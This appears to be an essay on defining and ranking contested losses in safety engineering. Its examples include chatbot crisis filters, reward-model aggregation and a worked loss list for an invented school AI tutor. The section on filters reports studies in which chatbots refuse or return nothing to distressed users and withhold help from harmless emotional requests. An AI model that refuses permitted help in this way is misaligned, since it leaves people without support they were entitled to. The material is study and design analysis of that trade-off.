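Listing both losses does not ensure that anyone weighs them fairly. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that long-term users had nearly twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke of people taking a placebo. The drug had earned $2.5 billion in 2003, 11% of the company's revenue. Leveson's book reports an analysis by Matthieu Couturier, who found that the problem was pressure on the people responsible for drug safety, not any obvious gap in their responsibilities. Earnings paid for marketing, which increased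 prescriptions and earnings further, while evidence of severe side effects emerged only after doctors had written millions of prescriptions. An analyst weighing two opposed losses should therefore also record who profits from each kind of mistake.

### Filters that prevent harm and withhold help

A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide involves the same kind of trade-off as drug approval. It may keep a user from getting information that helps them harm themselves, but it may also leave a user in distress without help.

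*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models support people in crisis, found a filter that often blocked replies to people in distress. One model returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide. A test that only rewards refusal would count all of those missing replies as successes. Its designers would have unintentionally ranked harmful replies as a worse loss than a failure to help, because they measured only the first.

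People who know the subject disagree about how bad a refusal is. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) treats an abrupt refusal as a harm in itself, because it can leave a distressed person feeling rejected. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a mental health professional said that just giving out a crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them", and a user worried that an unnecessary call to a crisis line could bring the police. The professionals still thought that crisis support from a chatbot was riskier than a referral.

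*EmoRSS* (2026), which describes a way to make models refuse fewer harmless requests from emotional users, allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the number of proper answers to 128 such requests rose from 110 to 119, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. If one request in a hundred were harmful, then out of 10,000 requests, about 700 more harmless ones would get a proper answer and one or two more harmful ones would succeed. If half were harmful, the figures would be about 350 and 78. Stakeholders who rank the losses identically could therefore still disagree about using the method if they expect different shares of harmful requests. The method did not increase harmful compliance in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the trade-off also depends on the model.

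Developers can sometimes avoid part of the choice, much as regulators do with a drug label. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to give harmful assistance from refusing to engage with someone who seeks help. A chatbot can withhold dangerous details and still talk with that person.

Software that assesses welfare claims can also err in either direction, by refusing someone who is entitled to help or paying someone who is not. By contrast, removing a companion app's pleas at bedtime harms hardly anyone but the company, so stakeholders have little to rank.

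### Six rules for combining rankings

When a conflict remains, someone needs a rule for settling it. These are the main candidates:

| Rule | How it settles a conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Groups vote on the losses two at a time | The votes can run in a circle, and a small group can lose every time |
| Weighted scores | Groups score each loss, and analysts add up the scores | Somebody must choose the weights, and groups can exaggerate |
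| Strict priority | Designers protect against the top loss first, whatever happens to the others | A tiny gain at the top outweighs a huge loss below |
| Veto by the worst affected | The group with most to lose can block a design | Several groups may claim the veto |
| A minimum for every group | Analysts reject any design that leaves a group below its minimum | Every design may fail, or several may pass |
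| Delegation | An accountable body decides and gives its reasons | One side may put pressure on that body |

Two of these rules fail in the drug case. Strict priority cannot rank the losses when both are deaths. Under a veto rule, patients whom the drug might kill and patients who might die without it could block each other, and the stalemate would keep the drug off the market. In practice, the United States delegates the decision to the FDA. According to Leveson's book, drug company fees provided more than half of its drug centre's funding in 2004, and some scientists and regulators feared that it had begun to treat the companies as its clients.

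Engineers often combine rules. For a NASA study of crewed space missions, Leveson and colleagues compared hundreds of possible designs using weighted averages of how severe each hazard was and how well engineers could mitigate it. The comparison first included damage to the environment, but managers removed it because every mission had to meet NASA's standards for protecting other planets. A design could not make up for contaminating a planet by doing better elsewhere, so nobody had to decide how much weight to give contamination.

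### A vote that runs in a circle

Suppose a college for adults wants an AI coach for people learning the local language. It asks its teachers, its student council and an association of its refugee students to each rank three losses. Students may finish the course unable to hold a conversation (learning), be unable to use the coach on an old phone (access), or have their voice recordings leaked (privacy). Many refugees fear that leaked recordings would reach the government they fled.

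| Group | Worst loss | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Learning | Access | Privacy |
| Student council | Access | Privacy | Learning |
| Refugee association | Privacy | Learning | Access |

Each group has one vote. Teachers and refugees put learning above access, so learning wins 2–1. Teachers and the student council put access above privacy, so access wins by the same margin. Those two results would put privacy last, but the student council and the refugees put privacy above learning, so the three majority votes don't produce a consistent ranking.

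The college could hold two rounds, comparing two losses in the first and the winner with the third loss in the second. Privacy wins if the first round compares learning with access, learning wins if it compares access with privacy, and access wins if it compares privacy with learning. Whoever picks the first pair can therefore choose the result.

Now suppose each group also scores how bad each loss would be, from 0 to 10:

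| Group | Learning | Access | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Student council | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Refugee association | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 19 |

The same scores put a different loss first under each of three rules. Adding the scores puts learning first. Letting the worst-affected group decide, meaning the group with the highest single score, puts privacy first. Weighting the scores by the number of people in each group puts access first. With 40 teachers, 800 students represented by the council and 160 refugees, access averages about 7.0, against 6.5 for privacy and 5.3 for learning.

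Scoring also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the student council gave access 10 and the other losses 0, access would rank first with a simple total of 18.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends far beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014, revised December 2025) explains, when there are more than two options, no procedure that works only from people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

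- It can handle any combination of rankings.
- It always produces an ordering, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No neutral formula can therefore turn every set of rankings into a fair group ranking, so choosing the rule is part of the college's decision. The college should choose it before anyone submits a ranking, so that nobody can pick a rule because it favors their own ranking.

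The theorem depends on conditions that people can reasonably give up, and it does not imply that groups can never decide well or that every vote will produce a cycle. The last condition rules out the Borda count, in which an option earns points for its position in each person's ranking, so that moving a third option can change the order of the other two. *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024) argues that this condition is unjustifiably strong. Dropping it would not help the college, though, because each loss is ranked first, second and third once, so a Borda count ends in a three-way tie.

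Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask for grades as well as rankings. Ordering options by their median grade can satisfy all five conditions, once the conditions are reworded for grades. Severity levels are grades, so stakeholders who assign losses to levels give more information than the rankings Arrow's theorem covers. However, they have to mean the same thing by "level 2". According to the encyclopedia, a closely related theorem applies when people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. The tile robot's levels partly avoid this problem with descriptions such as "requiring hospitalization". A team ranking eroded skills or false beliefs would need equally concrete descriptions. Even then, losses may tie, as they do at the college, where all three have a median score of 6.

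Circles also disappear when the options lie along one scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, under these conditions, majority voting among an odd number of people always produces an ordering, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The designs that the college must choose between might lie along one scale, even though learning, access and privacy do not.

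### What an average discards

Chatbot developers combine conflicting judgements whenever they train a model on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under idealised conditions these scores rank the answers as a Borda count would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training objective as a "hidden ballot box".

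A model could answer a distressed user with a long talk about the problem, general advice and a helpline number, or a refusal. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the replies in that order, while 45% rank the helpline first, the refusal second and the long talk last. Against one of the other two replies chosen at random, the long talk wins 55% of the time and the helpline 72.5%, so training favours the helpline. But many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict. The long talk then wins both of its comparisons and ranks first, so in this example the way developers process the data determines which reply users see.

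Halpern and colleagues observe that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that divide people. On a loss list, this would have the same drawback as filtering for consensus, because losses that fall heavily on a few people divide opinion and so would tend to rank lower. If 5 people in 100 rate a loss at 100 and the rest rate it at 10, its average rating is 14.5, which is lower than a nuisance that everybody rates at 30.

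PluriHarms shows that an average harm rating can hide substantial disagreement. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite 5,692 test requests to an AI at eleven levels of harmfulness, then chose 150, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred Americans each rated the harmfulness of every chosen request from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about requests of middling to high harmfulness, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

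These differences were partly systematic. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. Giving it the group's average ratings instead barely helped, with an error of about 25 points compared with 26 when it was given no ratings.

More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ratings, but demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained about 27%. Analysts therefore have to ask stakeholders for their rankings, because they cannot infer them from age or politics.

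The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, since the researchers chose requests likely to divide people. Some of the gain from personal ratings may also come from people using the scale differently, because one person's 70 may be another's 50. Even so, an analyst should report how the ratings are spread and who gave the highest. If the people most exposed to a loss also rate it worst, that is a reason to protect them that the average doesn't show.

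### Agreeing on a design instead of a ranking

Stakeholders who cannot agree on a ranking may still accept the same design. The college has three to choose from. An online coach would store recordings and adapt to each student. A smaller app would keep everything on the student's own phone, but only recent phones could run it. Or the college could install that app on tablets and lend them out. Here is how well each would protect against the three losses, out of 10:

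| Design | Learning | Access | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online coach | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| App on students' phones | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| App on lent tablets | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Each group can now judge the designs by its own priorities, using its earlier scores as weights. For the teachers, the tablets' weighted average is (9 × 7 + 6 × 7 + 3 × 8) ÷ 18 ≈ 7.2.

| Design | Teachers | Student council | Refugee association |
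|---|---|---|---|
| Online coach | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| App on students' phones | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| App on lent tablets | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The tablets are the student council's first choice and a close second for the other two groups, and they beat each rival 2–1 in a vote. The votes no longer form a circle because the designs lie along a scale, from the online coach through the tablets to the phones, and each group likes a design less the further it is from that group's favourite. These numbers are invented, and a real team should change its own slightly to see whether the choice stays the same.

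The teachers still believe that students will learn somewhat less with the tablets. The college should record that objection with its reasons, the evidence that would confirm it, and the name of whoever must look for that evidence. Engineering has a precedent for protecting dissent in the new structure for safety decisions that NASA set up after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Leveson's book lists four main requirements for that structure, one of which was that staff could fully express technical concerns, with a process for resolving conflicts and a channel for appeals.

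The college should also set a date for reviewing the choice. Reviews can fail, as the case of the drug Vioxx shows. Researchers did studies aimed at expanding its market, but never did the safety studies that the FDA recommended after approval. The FDA office that monitored drugs on sale could recommend a withdrawal, but only the office that approved new drugs could require one. To be useful, the college's review would need money for tests of unaided conversation, and a reviewer who did not choose the tablets but can overturn the choice.

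### When no such design exists

If the college cannot afford tablets, its remaining options are an online coach that scores 2 for privacy and an app that scores 3 for access. Both designs fail if every group insists on at least 5 for the loss it fears most. The team should first look for another option, such as storing recordings only for students who agree, or lending tablets only to students with old phones.

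Redesign cannot resolve every disagreement. A crisis filter may receive the same words from a person in danger and from a novelist. Without other information, it must treat them alike, so any setting that helps one will fail the other. When stakeholders must share a setting, they also cannot each choose their own. And no redesign will satisfy a stakeholder who objects to the product's existence.

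Somebody with authority over the system then has to decide which loss to accept. At the college, this would be the governors. They could refuse both designs, but students would then stay on the waiting list for conversation classes, which is also a loss. Whatever they choose, they should state in writing which loss they have accepted, who will bear it and how those people can appeal. If they choose the online coach, a refugee who will not risk being recorded should be able to join a class with a human teacher and still finish the course.

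## A worked loss list for a school tutoring assistant

Suppose a trust that runs 50 secondary schools in England buys an AI tutor for its 50,000 pupils, who are aged 11 to 16. The tutor explains mathematics and science, sets exercises and comments on essays, and pupils can use it at school or at home. Half the schools start in September 2027. The other half, the "late schools", start a year later and serve as a comparison group until then. The trust, the tutor and the figures are invented.

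The worries behind the list are real. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for English schools, has sections on privacy, mental health, cognitive development and manipulation, but none on pupils' work becoming more alike or on pupils who go without help. Davies (2026) reports in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the latest additions to the standards reflect discussions with pupils. The invented trust therefore puts pupils on the panel that drafts its list of losses, alongside parents, teachers, the vendor and human tutors.

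### The six entries

Every entry has the same eight fields, so gaps are easy to see. The first four describe the loss and how to observe it.

| Loss | Who loses | Indicator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm: a pupil dies or comes to serious harm | The pupil and their family | Deaths, hospital treatment and child protection cases in which an outside reviewer finds that a conversation with the tutor played a part | None; every case counts |
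| Unaided learning: pupils end the year less able to work without AI than they would otherwise have been | Pupils; later, their colleges and employers | Supervised tests of mathematics and writing, without AI | Late schools, allowing for pupils' earlier results |
| Steering: a pupil gives up sleep or free time they had wanted to keep | The pupil | Share of evening sessions that run past the stopping time the pupil chose | A random tenth of pupils, whose version never suggests one more exercise |
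| Sameness: pupils' essays contain fewer different ideas | Pupils, who learn from one another's ideas | Number of distinct ideas in 200 essays on one question, which teachers sort without knowing the school | 200 essays from late schools |
| Privacy: someone without permission learns a pupil's private information | The pupil and their family | Number of pupils affected by confirmed leaks | None; every case counts |
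| Lack of help: a pupil who is stuck on schoolwork goes without help | Pupils, especially those with nobody to ask at home | Share of stuck pupils still without help by the next lesson, from a random sample's homework diaries | The same diaries in the term before launch, when 20% went without |

The other fields record what counts as unacceptable, who decided that, and who disagreed.

| Loss | Threshold | Time horizon | Who set the threshold | Recorded dissent | Review date |
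|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | One case | Days to months | Governors, advised by child protection staff | Vendor: count only cases where the tutor was the main cause | After each case, and July 2028 |
| Unaided learning | 0.15 standard deviations below late schools | One year, then yearly until the youngest users leave in 2032 | Teachers and parents | Two parents: 0.05 | July 2028 |
| Steering | Two percentage points above baseline | One term | Pupil council | Careers adviser: this ignores steering in the choice of subjects | January 2028 |
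| Sameness | 15% fewer ideas | One year | English teachers | One head teacher: no loss if the essays are better | July 2028 |
| Privacy | One pupil | Days to discover, possibly a lifetime of effects | Data protection officer | Vendor: one misdirected message is not like a leak of 50,000 records | After each leak, and July 2028 |
| Lack of help | More than 20%, overall or among pupils with low earlier marks | One term | Pupils and teachers | Human tutors: compare with human tutoring, not with the term before launch | January 2028 |

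The steering entry is an outcome definition, and the careers adviser is right that it is narrow. The panel accepted it because it relies on the pupil's own earlier choice.

The human tutors also have a strong case. Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that real tutors in England have asked the government to consult them before it introduces AI tutoring, and that they fear the tools will lack human oversight. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) describes a study that supports their preference for human tutors. If the trust paid for its AI tutor by cutting human tutoring, fewer pupils might go without help, but many could get worse help. The panel recorded this objection but kept its baseline because most of the trust's pupils had never had a human tutor.

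### Why the learning threshold is 0.15

The two parents who wanted a threshold of 0.05 standard deviations lost the argument because detecting a difference that small takes about 6,400 independent pupils in each group. Pupils at one school are not independent, because they share teachers and a neighbourhood, so each extra pupil from the same school adds less information. If the trust tests *m* pupils at each school, and a share *ρ* of the variation in scores lies between schools, it has to divide the number of pupils by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to get the equivalent number of independent pupils.

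Suppose the trust tests 200 pupils at each of 25 schools, and *ρ* is 0.03 after allowing for earlier results. Its 5,000 pupils are then worth

5,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.03) ≈ 717

independent ones, enough to detect a difference of about 0.15. Testing all 1,000 pupils at every school would lower that only to 0.14. The trust would need more schools, and it has no more.

In a group of 100 pupils with the same earlier results, a fall of 0.15 would move the middle pupil down to about 44th place from the bottom. The entry should record that the number is 0.15 because the trust cannot detect a smaller fall, and that the parents never agreed a smaller fall was acceptable. Otherwise, a governor reading the list in 2030 could conclude that the parents had thought a fall of 0.1 was harmless.

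The comparison with the late schools also ends in September 2028, when they get the tutor. After that, the trust will have to compare new pupils with its records of earlier year groups, so it needs to keep some test questions secret and reuse them.

### From two losses to two constraints

Unaided learning and lack of help lead to these hazards and constraints:

- Hazard for unaided learning: the tutor does the steps that pupils are meant to practise.
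- Safety constraint: the tutor must not supply such a step until the pupil has made a genuine attempt at it.
- Hazard for lack of help: the tutor withholds help from a stuck pupil and no teacher knows.
- Safety constraint: if a pupil is still stuck after an attempt, the pupil must get usable help, or a teacher must learn of the problem, that same day.

The first constraint follows official thinking in England. In the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, Bridget Phillipson said that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before getting help, and that AI must not replace that effort. The school maths trial in Turkey suggests that a tutor with safeguards can avoid most of the damage. The second hazard leads to a loss in the worst outside conditions, when a pupil has nobody at home to ask.

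Leveson and Thomas advise against building a particular solution into a constraint, since a better one may turn up later, so neither constraint specifies how many attempts a pupil must make or what form the help takes. The designers still have to decide both, and satisfying one constraint makes the other harder to satisfy. When a 12-year-old types "I don't get it" under a fractions problem, the pupil may be lost or may just want to finish quickly.

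Suppose the trust assigns pupils at random to three versions for the first term. The versions differ in how many attempts a pupil must make before the tutor shows a step:

| Attempts required | Unaided test score, compared with late schools | Stuck pupils without help | Stuck pupils without help, among those with low earlier marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.21 | 7% | 9% |
| One | −0.08 | 11% | 17% |
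| Three | +0.02 | 19% | 31% |

If the list had covered only unaided learning, the trust would have chosen to require three attempts, which gave the best test scores. That version also stays under the 20% threshold for pupils as a whole. But among stuck pupils with low earlier marks, who most need a tutor, almost a third get no help. Requiring no attempt helps nearly everyone that evening but leaves them less able to do the work themselves.

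One attempt meets both thresholds, but the test score has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, so the true fall could be as large as 0.19. The trust can adopt that version, though it can't yet rule out the loss.

Teachers could ease the conflict by letting named pupils, such as those who have just begun to learn English, see a step without attempting it first. Those pupils would get less practice, so the trust would have to report their unaided scores separately.

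### A monitoring plan

In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas recommend watching the assumptions behind a safeguard as well as the losses themselves. For each warning sign, they ask analysts to record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it turns out to be false. The trust's plan could look like this:

| Loss | Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it is false |
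|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided learning | Pupils' attempts are genuine | Teachers read 300 attempts chosen at random | Monthly | If more than a fifth are filler, the vendor changes how the tutor recognises an attempt |
| Unaided learning | Few pupils at late schools use another AI tutor | Anonymous survey | Each term | Compare with earlier year groups instead |
| Lack of help | Teachers answer alerts by the next school day | Alert log | Weekly | Bring in cover staff; meanwhile the tutor gives fuller help |
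| Lack of help | The trust has not cut human tutoring | Staffing budget | Before each budget vote | The panel reviews the baseline and the human tutors' objection |

The assumption about alerts is the most likely to fail unnoticed. A teacher who gets three alerts a day will read them, but one who gets forty may stop. The handbook describes a similar failure before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. Two air traffic controllers were supposed to be on duty, but for some time only one had been working at night. The airline was also supposed to train its pilots to obey the onboard collision warning when a controller contradicted it, but had not done so for a long time. Either lapse could have served as a warning if anyone had been checking.

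Fuller help, the temporary remedy for unanswered alerts, gives pupils less practice, so the trust should limit it to perhaps two weeks.

Leveson and Thomas also say that people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals. They suggest agreeing on the response in advance, and possibly giving the checks to an independent body. At the trust, the manager who bought the tutor should not decide whether 22% of attempts is close enough to a fifth to ignore.

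### Five tests for a finished list

A list with every field filled in can still be useless, so the trust should first check whether an observation could show that each loss has occurred. Serious harm has the simplest threshold but is the hardest entry to check this way, because someone must judge whether a conversation contributed to the harm. The trust could appoint two reviewers and count a case if either thinks it did.

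The next test is whether the entry describes a loss or only a cause. According to the handbook, losses should not mention individual components or specific causes, such as "human error" or "brake failure". If an entry names a cause, analysts will focus on that cause and may overlook other ways the same loss could happen.

Outsiders should also be able to find each exclusion and the reason for it within a few minutes, and to challenge it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their guideline cannot force an analyst to be thorough, and that an analyst can use its flexibility to leave social factors out. Suppose the human tutors proposed "tutors lose paid work" and the governors struck it because they treat staffing as a separate decision. The published list should give the proposer, the people who struck the entry, their reason and the person to write to with a challenge.

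The people named in an entry should recognise it as something that could happen to them. Many 12-year-olds would recognise "I can do it with the tutor and then I can't do it in the exam", but not "0.15 standard deviations". The panel can read each loss aloud to pupils who did not help to write it and ask for an example. If the pupils describe something else, such as being too embarrassed to ask for help in class, the panel has either worded the loss badly or missed another loss.

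Finally, each entry should affect at least one design decision. The panel can check this by deleting an entry and seeing what changes. If "lack of help" had not been on the list, the trust would have required three attempts. Deleting "sameness" would change nothing, because nobody has yet derived a constraint from it. The designers could fix that by requiring the tutor not to suggest an argument for an essay until the pupil has written one down.

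Two proposals that the panel might have received show how an entry fails these tests and how to repair it:

| Proposed entry | What is wrong with it | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| "The tutor hallucinates" | It describes a fault in the software, and nobody loses anything until a pupil believes the answer | A pupil finishes a course believing something false about a topic on the syllabus |
| "Loss of pupil wellbeing" | No observation would settle whether it has occurred | A pupil in distress waits more than one school day to talk to an adult |

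In the first case, the original wording can move to the hazards, as "the tutor presents false statements as fact". The correction also shows that none of the six losses covers false beliefs about science, because the supervised tests cover only mathematics and writing. The trust could set a science quiz that includes the tutor's known mistakes among the possible answers, and compare the results with those of the late schools.

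The trust can observe the second corrected loss through its own records. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* that, under the new English guidance, tools should look for distress and flag worrying behaviour to safeguarding leads, the staff responsible for child protection. The trust can time how long each flagged pupil waits for a conversation. These records would leave out pupils whose distress the software missed, so someone would also need to ask a sample of pupils. Adding both losses would bring the list to eight, within PHASE's limit of ten.

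### How far analysts differ

Another team might have written a different list for the same tutor. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) observes that the control structure varies with the analyst's perspective and strongly affects the rest of an STPA. The researchers found that following fixed steps helped them organise their modelling, but they did not test whether the method is repeatable, meaning that different analysts applying it to the same system reach the same results.

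The most detailed evidence comes from CAST, an accident investigation method based on the same theory as STPA. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 safety practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The researchers supplied the control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors. Participants only had to match each factor to a part of the structure and say what kind of failure it was.

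Even so, when the researchers compared ten of the more experienced participants, one person's choices typically matched another's only 57% of the time, below the researchers' 80% standard for acceptable agreement. CAST still did better than the two other methods in the experiment. An earlier study of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol found a 65% overlap between analysts using CAST.

Most of the 30 participants had little or no experience of CAST and had one hour for the analysis, so trained teams might agree more. But real analysts have to draw the control structure and find the factors themselves, which gives them more room to differ.

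When the participants repeated the analysis four weeks later, their new choices matched their old ones only 54% of the time on average. They disagreed with themselves about as much as with one another, which suggests that much of the variation was noise rather than differences in outlook. Practitioners who applied STPA itself twice were also only weakly to moderately consistent.

STPA does better in studies that compare methods, but we learn less about analysts from them. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), students identified software safety requirements more effectively with STPA than with two older techniques, though they needed more time. STPA also performed best of the four methods that McCormack, Read and Hulme compared in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. However, a different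 analyst used each method, so STPA may have performed best only because its analyst was better than the others.

It is still unclear how much analysts differ when they choose losses. They probably differ more than when they sort causes, because choosing losses depends more on values. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect the result, and suggest that several analysts, or a deliberately diverse group, compare their lists of hazards and scenarios. They did not test this advice in their own three cases, where one researcher carried out the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them.

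Other research gives it some support. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that individuals using another risk assessment method did poorly against an expert analysis, but their pooled results did much better. When experts reviewed the risks that had counted as false alarms, they found some of them credible. But the CAST study warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds errors as well as correct findings.

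That warning matters less for losses than for causes, because a wrongly identified cause can lead engineers to fix something harmless. An unusual loss is valid if a stakeholder would refuse to accept it, and the panel can still remove duplicates and entries that describe causes.

Analysts with different backgrounds are likely to miss fewer losses between them. If three analysts each overlook 40% of the losses independently, all three will overlook only 0.4³, or about 6%, but if they have the same training and worries, they may all overlook the same 40%. The trust could ask a child protection officer, a mathematics teacher and a recent school leaver to draft separate lists before they meet, and keep any loss that only one of them listed until the whole panel has discussed it. To reduce the noise within each person's list, it could ask all three to draft again a month later without looking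 at their first attempt.

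## Whether safety engineering can handle disagreement about values

Analysts list different losses partly because they value different things. Some critics conclude that hazard analysis is the wrong tool for contested harms, however carefully a team uses it. Defenders have proposed extending the method to cover such harms, narrowing it to exclude them, or making it one part of a wider public process.

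### How a value judgement becomes a technical input

The objection is that safety engineering was developed for losses nobody disputed, such as aircraft crashes. Engineers could list these losses quickly and concentrate on the causes. When a harm is contested, many of the hardest decisions come in the first step, defining the losses, and engineering training does not qualify anyone to make them.

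When people disagree about what counts as a loss, the analyst still has to define it. The analyst chooses a wording, a threshold and a system boundary, then gives the loss a number and uses that number in every later table, as for loss of life. A parent who disagrees would have to find the choice among pages of diagrams, recognise it as a choice, and challenge it in the engineers' vocabulary. Critics therefore complain both that STPA doesn't itself resolve political disagreements and that it lets an analyst resolve them where the public cannot see.

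Even a unit of measurement can favour one side. In 1982 the physicists Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson pointed out that between 1950 and 1970 American coal mines became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by accidental deaths per miner. Both figures are correct, but a ministry that wants cheap energy will tend to use the first and a trade union the second, so an analyst who chooses either as the indicator helps one side.

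A dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, depended on a similar detail. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 40% of them people of colour, and the ACLU called it unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, although the company recommended 99% for policing.

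*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) argues that Amazon and the ACLU both valued protection but meant different things by it. Amazon considered the software safe if it worked as agreed with the customers who had bought it. The ACLU considered it safe only if it shielded vulnerable people from harm, and thought correcting a false match afterwards was too late. Further accuracy testing could not have settled which meaning to use.

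An STPA analyst would have had to choose between these meanings when drawing the system boundary. If the boundary includes only software used as instructed, a police officer who leaves the threshold at 80% is part of the environment. If it also includes how police departments work, Amazon has to address that officer's use of the software, for example by changing the default. Amazon suspended police use of the software in June 2020, during protests about the killing of George Floyd rather than about thresholds.

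### Why more information may not end the dispute

In a longer paper with the same main title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) write that every AI system needs "a consensus definition of what it would mean for it to be safe". They think the word "safe" is too vague to supply one. They describe three philosophical views of vagueness, each of which leads designers to rely on a different kind of feedback. Here is how each might apply to the line between persuasion and manipulation:

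| View | Where the line is | What designers tend to do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a sharp line, but nobody knows where | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour | Behaviour may be hard to observe, or already manipulated |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No amount of information would fix a line, because human values are too varied for one scheme | Reject the system | Rejection alone does not tell anyone what to build instead |
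| Semantic indeterminism | Each community draws its own line | Adopt one definition and aim for fair outcomes under it | Somebody still has to choose the definition |

Dobbe and colleagues prefer the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal. Suppose the college choosing a language coach cannot say whether better teaching or better privacy matters more. If the two were exactly equal, a trivial improvement to one, such as a single extra exercise, would settle the choice, but usually it does not. Scores from 0 to 10 cannot represent this situation, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

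Chang thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups, and acknowledge that this makes the choice political, since stakeholders have different interests and unequal power. The difficulty seems greater than that, because a person who commits to a career bears the consequences, whereas when a college commits to better teaching, the refugee students bear the risk of a leak.

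In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie explains how a dispute over a word can go on forever even though everyone in it argues reasonably. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. Some teams rely on speed, others on direction or spin. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does.

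A concept of this kind has five features. People use it to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably disagree about which part matters most. What counts as success can change unpredictably with circumstances. Finally, each side knows that others contest its use of the word and partly understands their reasons. Gallie's real examples include art and democracy, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, the Dutch welfare study, adds transparency.

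"An educated pupil" fits Gallie's account well, because education includes writing, calculation, judgement and perhaps now the skilful use of AI, and teachers weigh these differently. "Minimum separation between aircraft" does not fit at all. "Manipulation" is a term of blame, so the account applies to it only through the value that manipulation violates, which is making up one's own mind.

An analyst would naturally split the concept into two losses, one for writing unaided and another for writing with AI. The analyst can then measure both, but teachers will resume their quarrel about AI as soon as somebody has to rank the two. Gallie similarly considered saying that the speed team and the spin team are playing different games. He answered that every team is trying to live up to the same admired example from the past, and claims to do so best. Teachers on both sides of the quarrel likewise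 appeal to a tradition of good schooling.

Arguing can still be worthwhile because, as Gallie observed, evidence can convert a waverer and also carry some weight with people it does not convert. A head teacher who already had doubts about AI tutors might turn against them after reading the Turkish mathematics trial, while an enthusiast might only start asking for safeguards. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would take their opponents' arguments more seriously, but saw that they might instead give up on persuading their opponents and try to silence them. With a loss list, the likelier danger is that a vendor will call a loss "contested" to justify doing nothing about it.

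*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) makes a similar argument about public policy. Rittel and Webber write that a society with many sets of values has no undisputable public good, and that policies on social problems cannot be correct or false. They called such problems "wicked" and thought it senseless to speak of optimal solutions to them without severe qualifications. Their argument is strong against an analyst who claims to have found the best design, but weaker against one who claims only that a design avoids certain losses and who says which stakeholders named them.

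### Extending the method to anything people value

The simplest reply to the critics is that STPA already allows for contested harms, since the handbook lets a single stakeholder list any loss they find unacceptable. Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote both "Hard Choices" papers, evidently thinks the method can be adapted, since he later helped write PHASE and the Dutch welfare study.

Rismani and colleagues also point out that, without such a list, company policies and informal conversations among a few invited people currently largely decide which harms companies try to prevent. An analyst's table is a more obscure place to make political choices than open public debate, but it gives opponents something to quote, which an unrecorded conversation does not.

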